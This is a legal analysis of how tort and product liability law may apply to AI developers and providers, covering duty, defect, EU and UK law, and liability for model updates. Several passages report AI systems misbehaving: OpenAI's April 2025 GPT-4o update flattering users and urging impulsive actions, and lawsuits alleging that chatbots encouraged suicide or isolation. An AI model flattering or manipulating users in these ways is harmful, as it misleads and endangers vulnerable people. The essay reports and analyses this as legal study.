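In English law, a defendant may also be liable for what a third party does if the defendant created a source of danger that others could foreseeably set off. Lord Goff described this basis for liability in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). His example was *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), in which a boy threw a stone at horses that a driver had left unattended in a busy street, and they bolted. In *Smith*, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and damaged the buildings next door. The owner was not liable, because it did not know about earlier attempts to start fires and an empty cinema is not unusually dangerous.

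*Begum v Maran* went further, because the shipbroker had only sold a tanker. Hamida Begum's husband fell to his death while breaking up the ship on a beach in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal, on assumed facts, thought the claim unusual but arguable, largely because the price the broker accepted showed what kind of yard the ship would go to.

The UKJT allows for a similar claim against AI developers in rare cases. A&O Shearman reports that, in the taskforce's view, the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. That is a sensible reading of the cases, since the broker in *Begum* knew where one ship was going, while the developer of a general chatbot knows only that some users will be violent. A company selling a tool built to find weaknesses in other people's computers would be in a position much closer to the broker's, especially if it had evidence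 that a particular customer was a criminal.

### Does monitoring increase liability?

If OpenAI had never scanned its users' messages, nobody could allege that its staff had identified Van Rootselaar as a threat. A company that looks for danger therefore seems to take on more liability than one that chooses not to. A&O Shearman raises the same objection to the UKJT's suggestion that developers who issue safety updates may be more likely to have assumed a duty. Monitoring can also lead to privacy claims. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over outside reviewers reading users' conversations.

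The objection has some historical support. In *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Four years earlier, a service that did not moderate posts had escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to reverse the *Stratton Oakmont* result. After *Nelson*, Illinois changed its law to protect insurers that carry out safety inspections for employers.

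A&O Shearman replies that doing nothing is also risky, because a developer may owe a duty on other grounds and would then breach it by failing to deal with a known danger. Inaction would also make an injury, and so a claim, more likely. This argument is strong where the provider's own system creates the danger, because the law already expects a reasonable company to look for it. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where the alleged duty depends largely on what OpenAI's reviewers knew.

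The undertaking rules already address much of the objection. A provider that monitors badly is not liable for that alone, because the claimant must also show that the bad monitoring increased the risk or that someone relied on the monitoring. Liability falls mainly on companies that promise more than they deliver. They can reduce it by saying exactly what they will do, for example that staff review alerts only on weekdays, though a parent who reads that may decide not to use the service.

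The remaining problem is that a duty based on actual knowledge may discourage companies from looking for threats. A court could reduce this problem by limiting any duty to warn to cases where trained staff had found a serious threat to an identifiable person, and by accepting a reasonable decision not to call the police. Even then, a company that employed no reviewers would never face the duty. Legislators can prevent this by making safeguards compulsory. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and lets people injured by a violation sue. A covered operator cannot lower its risk by having no protocol. The statute does not require anyone to report a user who threatens somebody else.

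## When is an AI system a defective product?

A claimant who cannot prove that a provider was careless may still recover if a defective product caused the injury. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and hit a man in the forehead. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people who suffer them are powerless to protect themselves. By the late 1970s most American states had a similar rule.

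Manufacturers also know far more than their customers about a product's design and the alternatives to it. Sanchez (2025) explains in *Are Apps Products?* that if victims always had to prove negligence, a manufacturer could save money by skipping safety measures and expect nobody outside the company to find out. That argument fits AI providers well, since they hold the test results and incident reports.

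### Three kinds of defect

The volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, published in 1998, recognises three kinds of defect:

- a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack
- a design defect, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe
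- a warning defect, where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks.

A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care, so a person harmed by AI would most like to prove this kind of defect. Suppose a provider's published rules say that its chatbot must never recommend a drug dose, and one day it recommends one. The user could argue that this answer is a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle. The provider would reply that every user has the same model, and that the model is known to give a small rate of bad answers. A court would probably accept this reply, because otherwise the provider would be liable for every mistake, however good the system was. A server running a corrupted copy of the model would be a clearer example of a manufacturing defect.

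A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether someone would have acted on the warning. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring her to, and let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

### Testing a design

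California has two tests for a defective design, both from *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states, the plaintiff must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits, and usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design.

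In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the consumer-expectation test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The plaintiff's ankles had broken when a collision pushed a wheel into her car's floor, and ordinary drivers do not know how well a car should withstand that. By analogy, jurors would not need an expert to tell them that a chatbot should not encourage a child to kill himself, but they would need one to decide how often a good system should miss a dangerous combination of medicines. Notices that a chatbot makes mistakes may also lower consumers' expectations of it.

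A design defect in AI can be hard to prove in practice because, as National Law Review points out, often nobody can explain in enough detail for traditional defect analysis why a generative system made a particular choice. A plaintiff will therefore usually have to compare the system with a safer version.

### How close this comes to negligence

The risk-utility test resembles Learned Hand's formula, since both weigh the burden of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent. Foreseeability also matters to both.

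A manufacturer has to design for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. According to *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025), users widely believed the app would reward them for using it at more than 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the parents pursue a claim for negligent design. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that teenagers predictably use as a counsellor.

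In *Anderson v Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer sued for failing to warn may defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the risk when it sold the product. This brings back much of the negligence inquiry, but the test is harder on the manufacturer because it depends on what scientists could have known rather than what a reasonable company would have found out.

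Calling a design claim "strict" still makes some difference. The claimant can focus on the product without finding out who at the company made the bad decision, and in California the manufacturer has to justify the design. Companies that merely sold the product may also be liable. But a hospital that uses a faulty AI tool usually is not strictly liable, because American courts generally treat hospitals as providing a service.

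Most plaintiffs plead both negligence and strict liability, in case the judge decides that the system is not a product. The Los Angeles jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for negligent design shows that they may lose little if that happens. After the verdict, SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* was still urging California to recognise social-media features as products.

### The mushroom book and the flight chart

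The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count as products if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the case of the two mushroom hunters, the appeals court rejected strict liability as well as negligence. It reasoned that a book's paper and print could be a product but its ideas could not, so a reader misled by the text had no product claim. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

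By contrast, the same court had already accepted in *Aetna v Jeppesen* (1981) that a flight chart was a defective product. An airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The figures on the pilots' chart were correct, but it showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales that looked the same. In *Saloomey v Jeppesen* (1983), another appeals court upheld strict liability for a chart that wrongly showed full landing guidance at a West Virginia airport. In *Brocklesby v United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable even though it had taken the faulty landing procedure from the government.

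The judges in *Winter* reconciled these results by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about using a compass. They added in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result for which it was designed. On that reasoning, tumour-detection software resembles a chart because it has one technical function and professionals act directly on its output. A general chatbot discussing a user's marriage is closer to the book. An app that identifies mushrooms from photographs is a hard case because the user treats it as an instrument, but its answer could match a page of the book word for word.

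*Brocklesby* would be particularly useful against AI developers, who might otherwise blame their training data. But the chart cases are a narrow exception. In an order in the social-media litigation, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) noted that the Restatement's drafters thought it better to treat a false chart as a misrepresentation. The claimant would then have to rely on rules such as section 311, under which she must prove carelessness.

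### Judging an app feature by feature

Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who wrote that order, considered the alleged defects one at a time, asking whether each feature resembled something tangible and whether the complaint was really about content. She rejected the sweeping arguments from both sides, that social-media platforms were products merely because the companies employed "product managers", or services merely because people used them to communicate.

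Parental controls counted as products because they resemble child-resistant locks on medicine bottles, and tools for limiting screen time counted because they resemble the timers people have long used. A needlessly complicated process for deleting an account also counted, since users completed it without help from the companies' staff. The judge dismissed the product claims under Ohio law because Ohio's statute covers only tangible things.

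She also had to distinguish *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), which could be an obstacle for anyone suing over AI advice. New Jersey courts used a statistical model to help decide which defendants to release before trial, and a man they released killed the plaintiff's son. A federal appeals court held that the model was not a product, partly because information and recommendations are not products. The decision is not binding precedent, and the model, unlike ChatGPT, was not distributed commercially.

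According to Sanchez, no American appeals court had directly decided by late 2025 whether consumer software is a product. Trial judges disagree, and the Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service. Sanchez proposes treating any app or feature as a product if it has an interface intended for consumers. ChatGPT would clearly qualify, but a foundation model that businesses reach only through their own software might not. Custom software written for one customer usually counts as a service.

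### Garcia and the ideas within the app

Judge Conway followed a Florida trial court's decision in *Brookes v Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting drivers. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from its design, not from any ideas it expressed.

Garcia's complaint included both kinds of allegation, as the order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explains. Some concerned content, such as the characters' sexual messages and their remarks about suicide. Others concerned design:

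- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it had no way for users to report problems
- users could not exclude indecent content
- its characters had human mannerisms.

Judge Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

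The ruling came at the pleading stage, and in July 2025 the judge refused to certify an early appeal, according to National Law Review. Other defendants still contest the point. In May 2026 Google asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability does not fit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). No ruling on that motion has been reported.

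### Google as component supplier

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Judge Conway applied Florida's rule on component suppliers. Under that rule, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. A supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating a component into the product's design, and the product became defective as a result and caused the harm.

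The judge held that Garcia's allegations about Google's role in the app were sufficient. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model was first built there, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised processors Google supplied through its cloud service. The app's use of technology similar to a model Google had made public was not enough by itself. The judge contrasted Garcia's allegations with a case about a company that had merely worked with a carmaker on the design of its seats.

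Her reliance on the processors is the weakest part of the reasoning, because processors run safe and dangerous models alike. A foundation model developer is a more natural component supplier, since its model generates every word the user reads. The developer would cite a 1996 appeals decision that DuPont was not liable for jaw implants another company had made with its Teflon, which was safe for many other uses. That defence seems good if the application developer removed safeguards or used the model in a way nobody had tested. It is weaker if the model had the dangerous tendency before the application developer received it.

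Judge Conway also let a claim proceed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. She distinguished *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court found that Twitter had treated Islamic State's supporters like any other users, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. A developer that sells access to its model on the same terms to everyone would have more in common with Twitter.

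Claims against component suppliers matter most when the application developer cannot pay. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI has declared bankruptcy.

### When the words do the harm

Courts can fairly easily separate an app from the ideas it conveys when the complaint is about a missing age check. This is much harder in the suits over the pastor's delayed care and the epilepsy patient's death, because both claims depend on the allegation that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice.

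Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approach would probably exclude much of a case about bad advice from an AI system. She favoured claims about "content-agnostic" features, and nobody can correct bad medical advice without changing the content. Judge Conway's reasoning could let the whole case in, because no harmful answer would be possible without the developer's design choices. Her own list of design choices already mixes design with content, since the characters stuttered in text and a filter for indecent content works on words.

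A more workable approach would be to treat a single answer as expression and the system's tendency to produce such answers as part of its design. In a hypothetical test, an expert asks a chatbot 10,000 questions about stopping epilepsy medicine, and 60 of the answers contain a dangerous schedule. A modified version that refuses to write schedules and refers users to a doctor produces only 3 such answers.

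60 − 3 = 57 dangerous answers avoided

57 ÷ 60 = 95%

The comparison gives the jury a reasonable alternative design. It also helps establish factual cause, since the modified version probably would not have given the answer that harmed the patient. The provider could still show that the change made the chatbot much less useful to everyone else.

*Winter* did not require Putnam to make its book safer by paying an expert to check it, which is an objection to requiring safer design from AI providers. But a provider, unlike Putnam, can measure how often its system gives dangerous answers. The concern about discouraging authors is also weaker where no author wrote the passage, although providers raise their own free-speech defences. Courts have not settled the question, and a claimant whose case consists of one wrong answer will probably need a negligence claim too.

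Plaintiffs are already drafting their complaints with this in mind. A North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently released a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school-issued laptops, and that the chatbot "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). Their allegations focus first on the chatbot's release to children and then on its output.

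### The Consumer Protection Act in Britain

The British Act of 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, including a component of other goods, and does not mention software. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), which concerned software that had overestimated a city's population for tax purposes, a Court of Appeal judge remarked that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program alone is not. The remark did not decide the case, but it supports the UKJT's view that the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

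Where the Act applies, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court held the suppliers liable. The Act gives producers a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow them to discover the defect, but the judge held that this defence did not apply once the general risk was known.

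By analogy, the maker of a scanner with built-in AI could not use that defence merely because nobody could have predicted which tumour the AI would miss. Its better argument would be that people are not entitled to expect perfect detection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, another High Court judge took a more flexible approach and allowed a product's benefits to count in deciding whether it was defective.

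In 2025 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to English law, began reviewing the Act, including how it applies to software and AI. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. Any change to the definition of a product would need legislation.

### The new European directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 expressly defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to implement it. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

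The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so an injured person may be able to sue both the foundation model developer and the application developer. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects introduced by a later update.

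Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
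- **Complex products.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They would help the scan patient most in a country such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. A similar rule would change less in England, where the patient only has to show that a fact is more likely than not to be true.

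The directive does not fully settle liability for harmful words, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a reader suffered a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not one of the inherent characteristics of the printed paper. Chatbot providers will cite that case, but generating answers is a chatbot's main function, so a claimant would have a good argument that a tendency to give dangerous answers is a defect in the software itself.

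### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The Act would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused their harm.

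There is no report that Congress has passed the bill. A year after its introduction, several senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. American claimants therefore depend on state law for now.

### Losses that product liability leaves out

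Strict product liability mainly compensates people who have suffered physical harm. The EU directive lets only individuals claim. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not data used for professional purposes or property used exclusively for them. The British Act also excludes business property, and property claims of £275 or less. None of the three systems compensates pure economic loss or lets the buyer recover the value of the defective product itself.

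The dialysis clinic example shows how much this matters to a business. The table assumes the AI tool that mixed the treatment fluid was defective and counted as a product in each legal system.

| Loss | Most American states | British Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury and lost wages, $90,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs to the clinic's machines, $60,000 | Usually | No | No |
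| Clinic's income for seven days, $70,000 | Usually | No | No |
| Supplier's lost sales, $15,000 | No | No | No |

In Europe the clinic could recover only under its contract or through a negligence claim under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

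## Who is liable when a model update causes harm?

Courts usually judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer, but an AI model running on the provider's servers never leaves. The provider can change it overnight for every user, including people who have spent months learning to trust it and businesses that tested their own software with the old version.

Replacing a model is an act, so someone injured by the new version does not have to prove an undertaking or a special relationship, as she would if the provider had merely failed to help her. She can argue that the provider should have taken more care over the change or kept the old version.

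It is less clear that a provider has acted when it knows about a dangerous fault and never fixes it. A provider that hosts the model is still generating every answer, so leaving the fault in place looks like carelessness in a continuing activity, like a driver's failure to set the handbrake. If customers run the model on their own machines, the provider has a better argument that it has only failed to help.

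An update can also cause harm even if the new model is better by every general measure. Suppose a pharmacy's software reads only the first three warnings the model lists, and the old version always put the most serious one first. If the new version lists them alphabetically, the software may drop the most serious one. The careless act would be changing the model without telling the people who had built on it. Most unannounced changes like this cost businesses only money, so those businesses will usually have to rely on their contracts rather than negligence law.

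### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

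OpenAI trained the model by scoring its answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this version it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery.

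OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

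Suppose a user stopped taking his medicine that weekend because the model praised the idea, and became seriously ill. OpenAI's account would help him prove breach. The company had thought about this risk, and its testers had noticed something odd. A few more days of testing would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm to the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI would answer that it had run its usual checks and that its testers' doubts were vague. The quick reversal reduced the number of people at risk, but it would not excuse a careless release.

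American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the defendant adopted after the accident, because companies might otherwise avoid adopting them. This rule would probably exclude evidence that OpenAI added sycophancy tests afterwards. It would be less likely to exclude the company's description of what its staff knew before the release. In *Ault v International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability, so a plaintiff there has a further reason to plead strict liability as well as negligence.

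OpenAI would also struggle to blame the model. Mandagere reports that the UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited independence does not usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately.

### Injuries blamed on the move to GPT-4o

The best-known lawsuits are about GPT-4o in general, not the April update. Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, and Zane Shamblin died about three months after OpenAI withdrew it. Their families mainly blame OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 with what they say were inadequate safeguards.

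Shamblin's parents sued in Los Angeles in November 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that their son began using ChatGPT for homework and that, after the upgrade to GPT-4o, it encouraged him to withdraw from other people until he became dependent on it and severely depressed. They plead defective design and failure to warn, both as negligence and as strict liability. They argue that OpenAI could feasibly have built a safer product, such as one that ended conversations about self-harm. No court has tested these allegations.

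After an upgrade, plaintiffs can point to the older model as an alternative design, because the company was running it until the switch. An expert can send the same messages to both models. But timing alone does not prove that the upgrade caused a user's decline, which is also the problem with the timing evidence in *Raine*. OpenAI could also show that GPT-4o handled other dangerous conversations better than its predecessor, and a jury applying the risk-utility test would have to weigh those improvements.

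OpenAI's account of the April update would probably help the Shamblins more than the Raines. On 2 May 2025, while Shamblin was still alive, the company wrote that it had become clear people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. After that, OpenAI could hardly call such use unforeseeable. But by then it had also restored a version that it considered more balanced.

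### The CrowdStrike outage

Courts have come closest to ruling on a harmful update in the litigation over CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software protects computers against hackers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million.

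Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court for breach of contract, gross negligence, strict product liability, computer trespass and fraud, among other claims. CrowdStrike asked the judge to dismiss the suit, citing a contract that limited its liability and Georgia's economic loss rule, NBC Philadelphia reports.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta sue CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass, and on a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to create an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The case was at the pleading stage, so Delta still has to prove the facts it alleges.

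The judge declined to set aside the economic loss rule, although Delta argued that applying it would defeat what the two companies intended. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her reply that both were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have written their contract to avoid the rule. Delta's surviving tort claims therefore depend on duties that exist apart from the contract.

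Georgia law defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, and the judge relied on that allegation. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". For its trespass claim, Delta separately alleged that it had turned off automatic updates and that this one reached its computers anyway.

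Gross negligence could also determine how much Delta recovers, because Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual limit on damages against a party that was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike says Delta will receive single-digit millions of dollars at most if the limit holds, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Gizmodo reports that the company also says Delta was an "outlier" that refused its help.

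The case moved on to discovery after the ruling, and no judgment on liability has been reported. Other airlines' losses may never lead to such a judgment. In July 2026, a cyber insurer told an Illinois court that third parties had already fully compensated United Airlines for the outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Passengers fared worse than Delta. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action because the Airline Deregulation Act bars state-law claims related to airline services. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court held that the Act applied even though the passengers had sued the software company instead of the airlines. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a software supplier owes a duty to its customers' customers. Passengers who had lost only money would also have had to overcome the economic loss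 rule.

The analogy with AI is limited because a worse model is harder to detect than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed computers as soon as they loaded it and would have been caught by a single test. A worse model still answers most questions well, so a provider can run many sensible tests without finding the bad answers. OpenAI had tested its April update in several ways, so a claim of gross negligence against the company would be much weaker than Delta's. The ruling in Delta's case is most useful to a business whose provider released a new version with almost no testing, or forced one on a customer that had refused it.

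### Warnings and recalls after a sale

General Motors discovered that the power brakes on some of its 1953 Buicks could fail. It sent dealers repair kits but did not warn the owners. One owner whose brakes had failed took his car to a dealer, where a mechanic forgot about the fault, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. In *Comstock v General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that General Motors should have warned owners as soon as it knew of the danger, and that the mechanic's mistake did not excuse the company.

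Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability generalises this duty. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people who need a warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
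- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions protect a company that sold lawnmowers through shops twenty years ago and does not know who owns them now. They would give much less protection to a provider whose users have accounts, because it can message them within minutes. The harder question would be when the provider should have known about the risk. If reports of one dangerous answer arrived among millions of ordinary complaints, a court would have to decide how quickly a reasonable company would have noticed the pattern.

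A provider may need to warn users even after it quickly fixes a model. OpenAI's rollback stopped new sycophantic answers but did not correct advice that users had already received. If a provider learns that, over a weekend, its model's answers advised users to stop taking their epilepsy medicine, it would probably be reasonable to expect the provider to contact those users.

Section 11 is narrower. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government lawfully ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The drafters were worried about the cost of finding and altering products already in use, but this concern hardly applies to a hosted model, which the provider can correct in one place. Some states go further. California, for example, lets a jury decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or modified a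 dangerous product.

### Updates under the European directive

Under the new European directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from something within its control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product is within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through a third party.

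This would cover most hosted AI systems from launch to retirement. A claimant would not have to argue about whether the harm came from an act or an omission, because releasing an update that makes a medical assistant dangerous can lead to the same liability as failing to correct a dangerous one.

The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. Releasing a better version does not make the old one defective, so a developer may keep an older model running beside a more accurate one as long as the older model is still as safe as people are entitled to expect.

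An update may also change which law applies. A model released before the new directive applies would ordinarily stay under the 1985 rules. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, and a software update may count as a substantial modification. If a provider substantially changes a 2025 model in 2027, a claimant would have a good argument that the new directive applies.

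### Does issuing updates create a duty?

The UKJT suggests that a company may assume a duty of care by issuing safety updates. A&O Shearman notes that this suggestion relies on a case about bitcoin, the Court of Appeal's *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023).

Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that it owned about $4 billion in bitcoin and had lost the private keys, the codes needed to move it, in a hack. It sued the developers who maintained the bitcoin software to make them write a patch that would give it back control of the coins. The developers replied that they were a loose and changing group with no such power.

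The High Court rejected the claim without a trial in 2022, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that, on Tulip's account, only the developers held the passwords needed to change the code, so an owner who found a bug and wrote a fix could not apply it without the developers. He thought it arguable that the owners had entrusted their property to the developers, who might therefore have a duty to fix bugs reported to them.

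An AI claimant could borrow the argument about control. Nobody outside OpenAI can alter the model behind ChatGPT, and a hospital that finds a fault in its scan-reading software has to wait for the developer to correct it. But the ruling supports this argument less than the taskforce's use of it may suggest:

- The court held only that there was a serious issue to be tried. Tulip dropped the case in April 2024, according to Freshfields, so no judge decided whether the duty existed.
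- The claim concerned a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation of single-minded loyalty like that of a trustee. Tulip accepted that its negligence claim depended on it. An AI company that sells subscriptions is plainly also acting for itself.
- The case was about protecting property that the claimant already owned, not about the quality of a service.

The most useful passage for a negligence claim may be from Mrs Justice Falk, the High Court judge who ruled against Tulip. She accepted that developers who, for their own benefit, issued an update that compromised users' security had "arguably assumed some responsibility" by making it. But she thought they could not realistically owe a continuing duty to stay in their roles and provide every future update. Together these remarks suggest that a company can sensibly be expected to take care over any update it issues, but not to keep issuing updates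 indefinitely.

The worry that such a duty would discourage safety fixes is easier to answer than the same worry about monitoring. A developer can reduce its risk of liability by saying how long it will support a version, so that customers do not keep relying on it after support ends. The European directive largely removes the incentive to do nothing, since a company cannot escape liability by failing to supply a necessary safety update when it could have done so.

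### A patient hurt after an ignored notice

Suppose an application developer sells hospitals a tool that labels messages from patients recovering from surgery as urgent or routine. The tool runs on another company's model. In March the model's provider emails the developer that a new version, which handles long messages differently, will replace the old one on 1 June. The developer does not retest the tool. In June the tool marks a patient's long message about fever and confusion as routine. Nobody reads it for two days, and she loses a leg to an infection.

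The patient's best claim is probably against the application developer, which made a narrow tool for hospitals and could foresee that a missed message might injure someone. According to Mandagere, the UKJT expects judges to look closely at the AI that was deployed and tested. After 1 June the hospital was using a version of the tool that nobody had tested.

She must also show that retesting would have prevented the injury. Suppose her expert now runs 500 old urgent messages through both versions. The old version misses 5, and the new version misses those 5 plus 35 others.

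5 + 35 = 40 messages missed by the new version

35 ÷ 40 = 87.5% of those missed only because of the update

On these invented figures, the update probably made the difference to her message. The developer would have seen the decline if it had run the same test in April, and could then have sent long messages to a nurse until it had corrected the tool. If the new version had missed only 8, the update would account for 3 of them, or 37.5%, and the patient could not prove her case from the figures alone. A small decline can therefore injure people even if none of them can show that it affected them. Rerunning her own message on both versions would be better evidence.

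The hospital would probably be liable too, under its non-delegable duty to patients. The provider has a good defence, since it warned a business that could test the change and had more than two months to do so. The defence would be weaker if the provider had promised only "improved performance" in its email while its own tests showed that the new version often overlooked symptoms.

An application developer can often avoid sudden changes by pinning a version, which means setting its software to request one dated version of a model until the provider retires it. Otherwise, the software may request a general model name that always leads to the newest version. The table shows how blame would probably shift under different facts. No court has decided a case like these.

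| Change in the facts | Who would probably bear most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model without notice | The provider, though the developer shares the blame if it chose to receive every new version automatically |
| The developer pins the old version and the provider switches it anyway | The provider |
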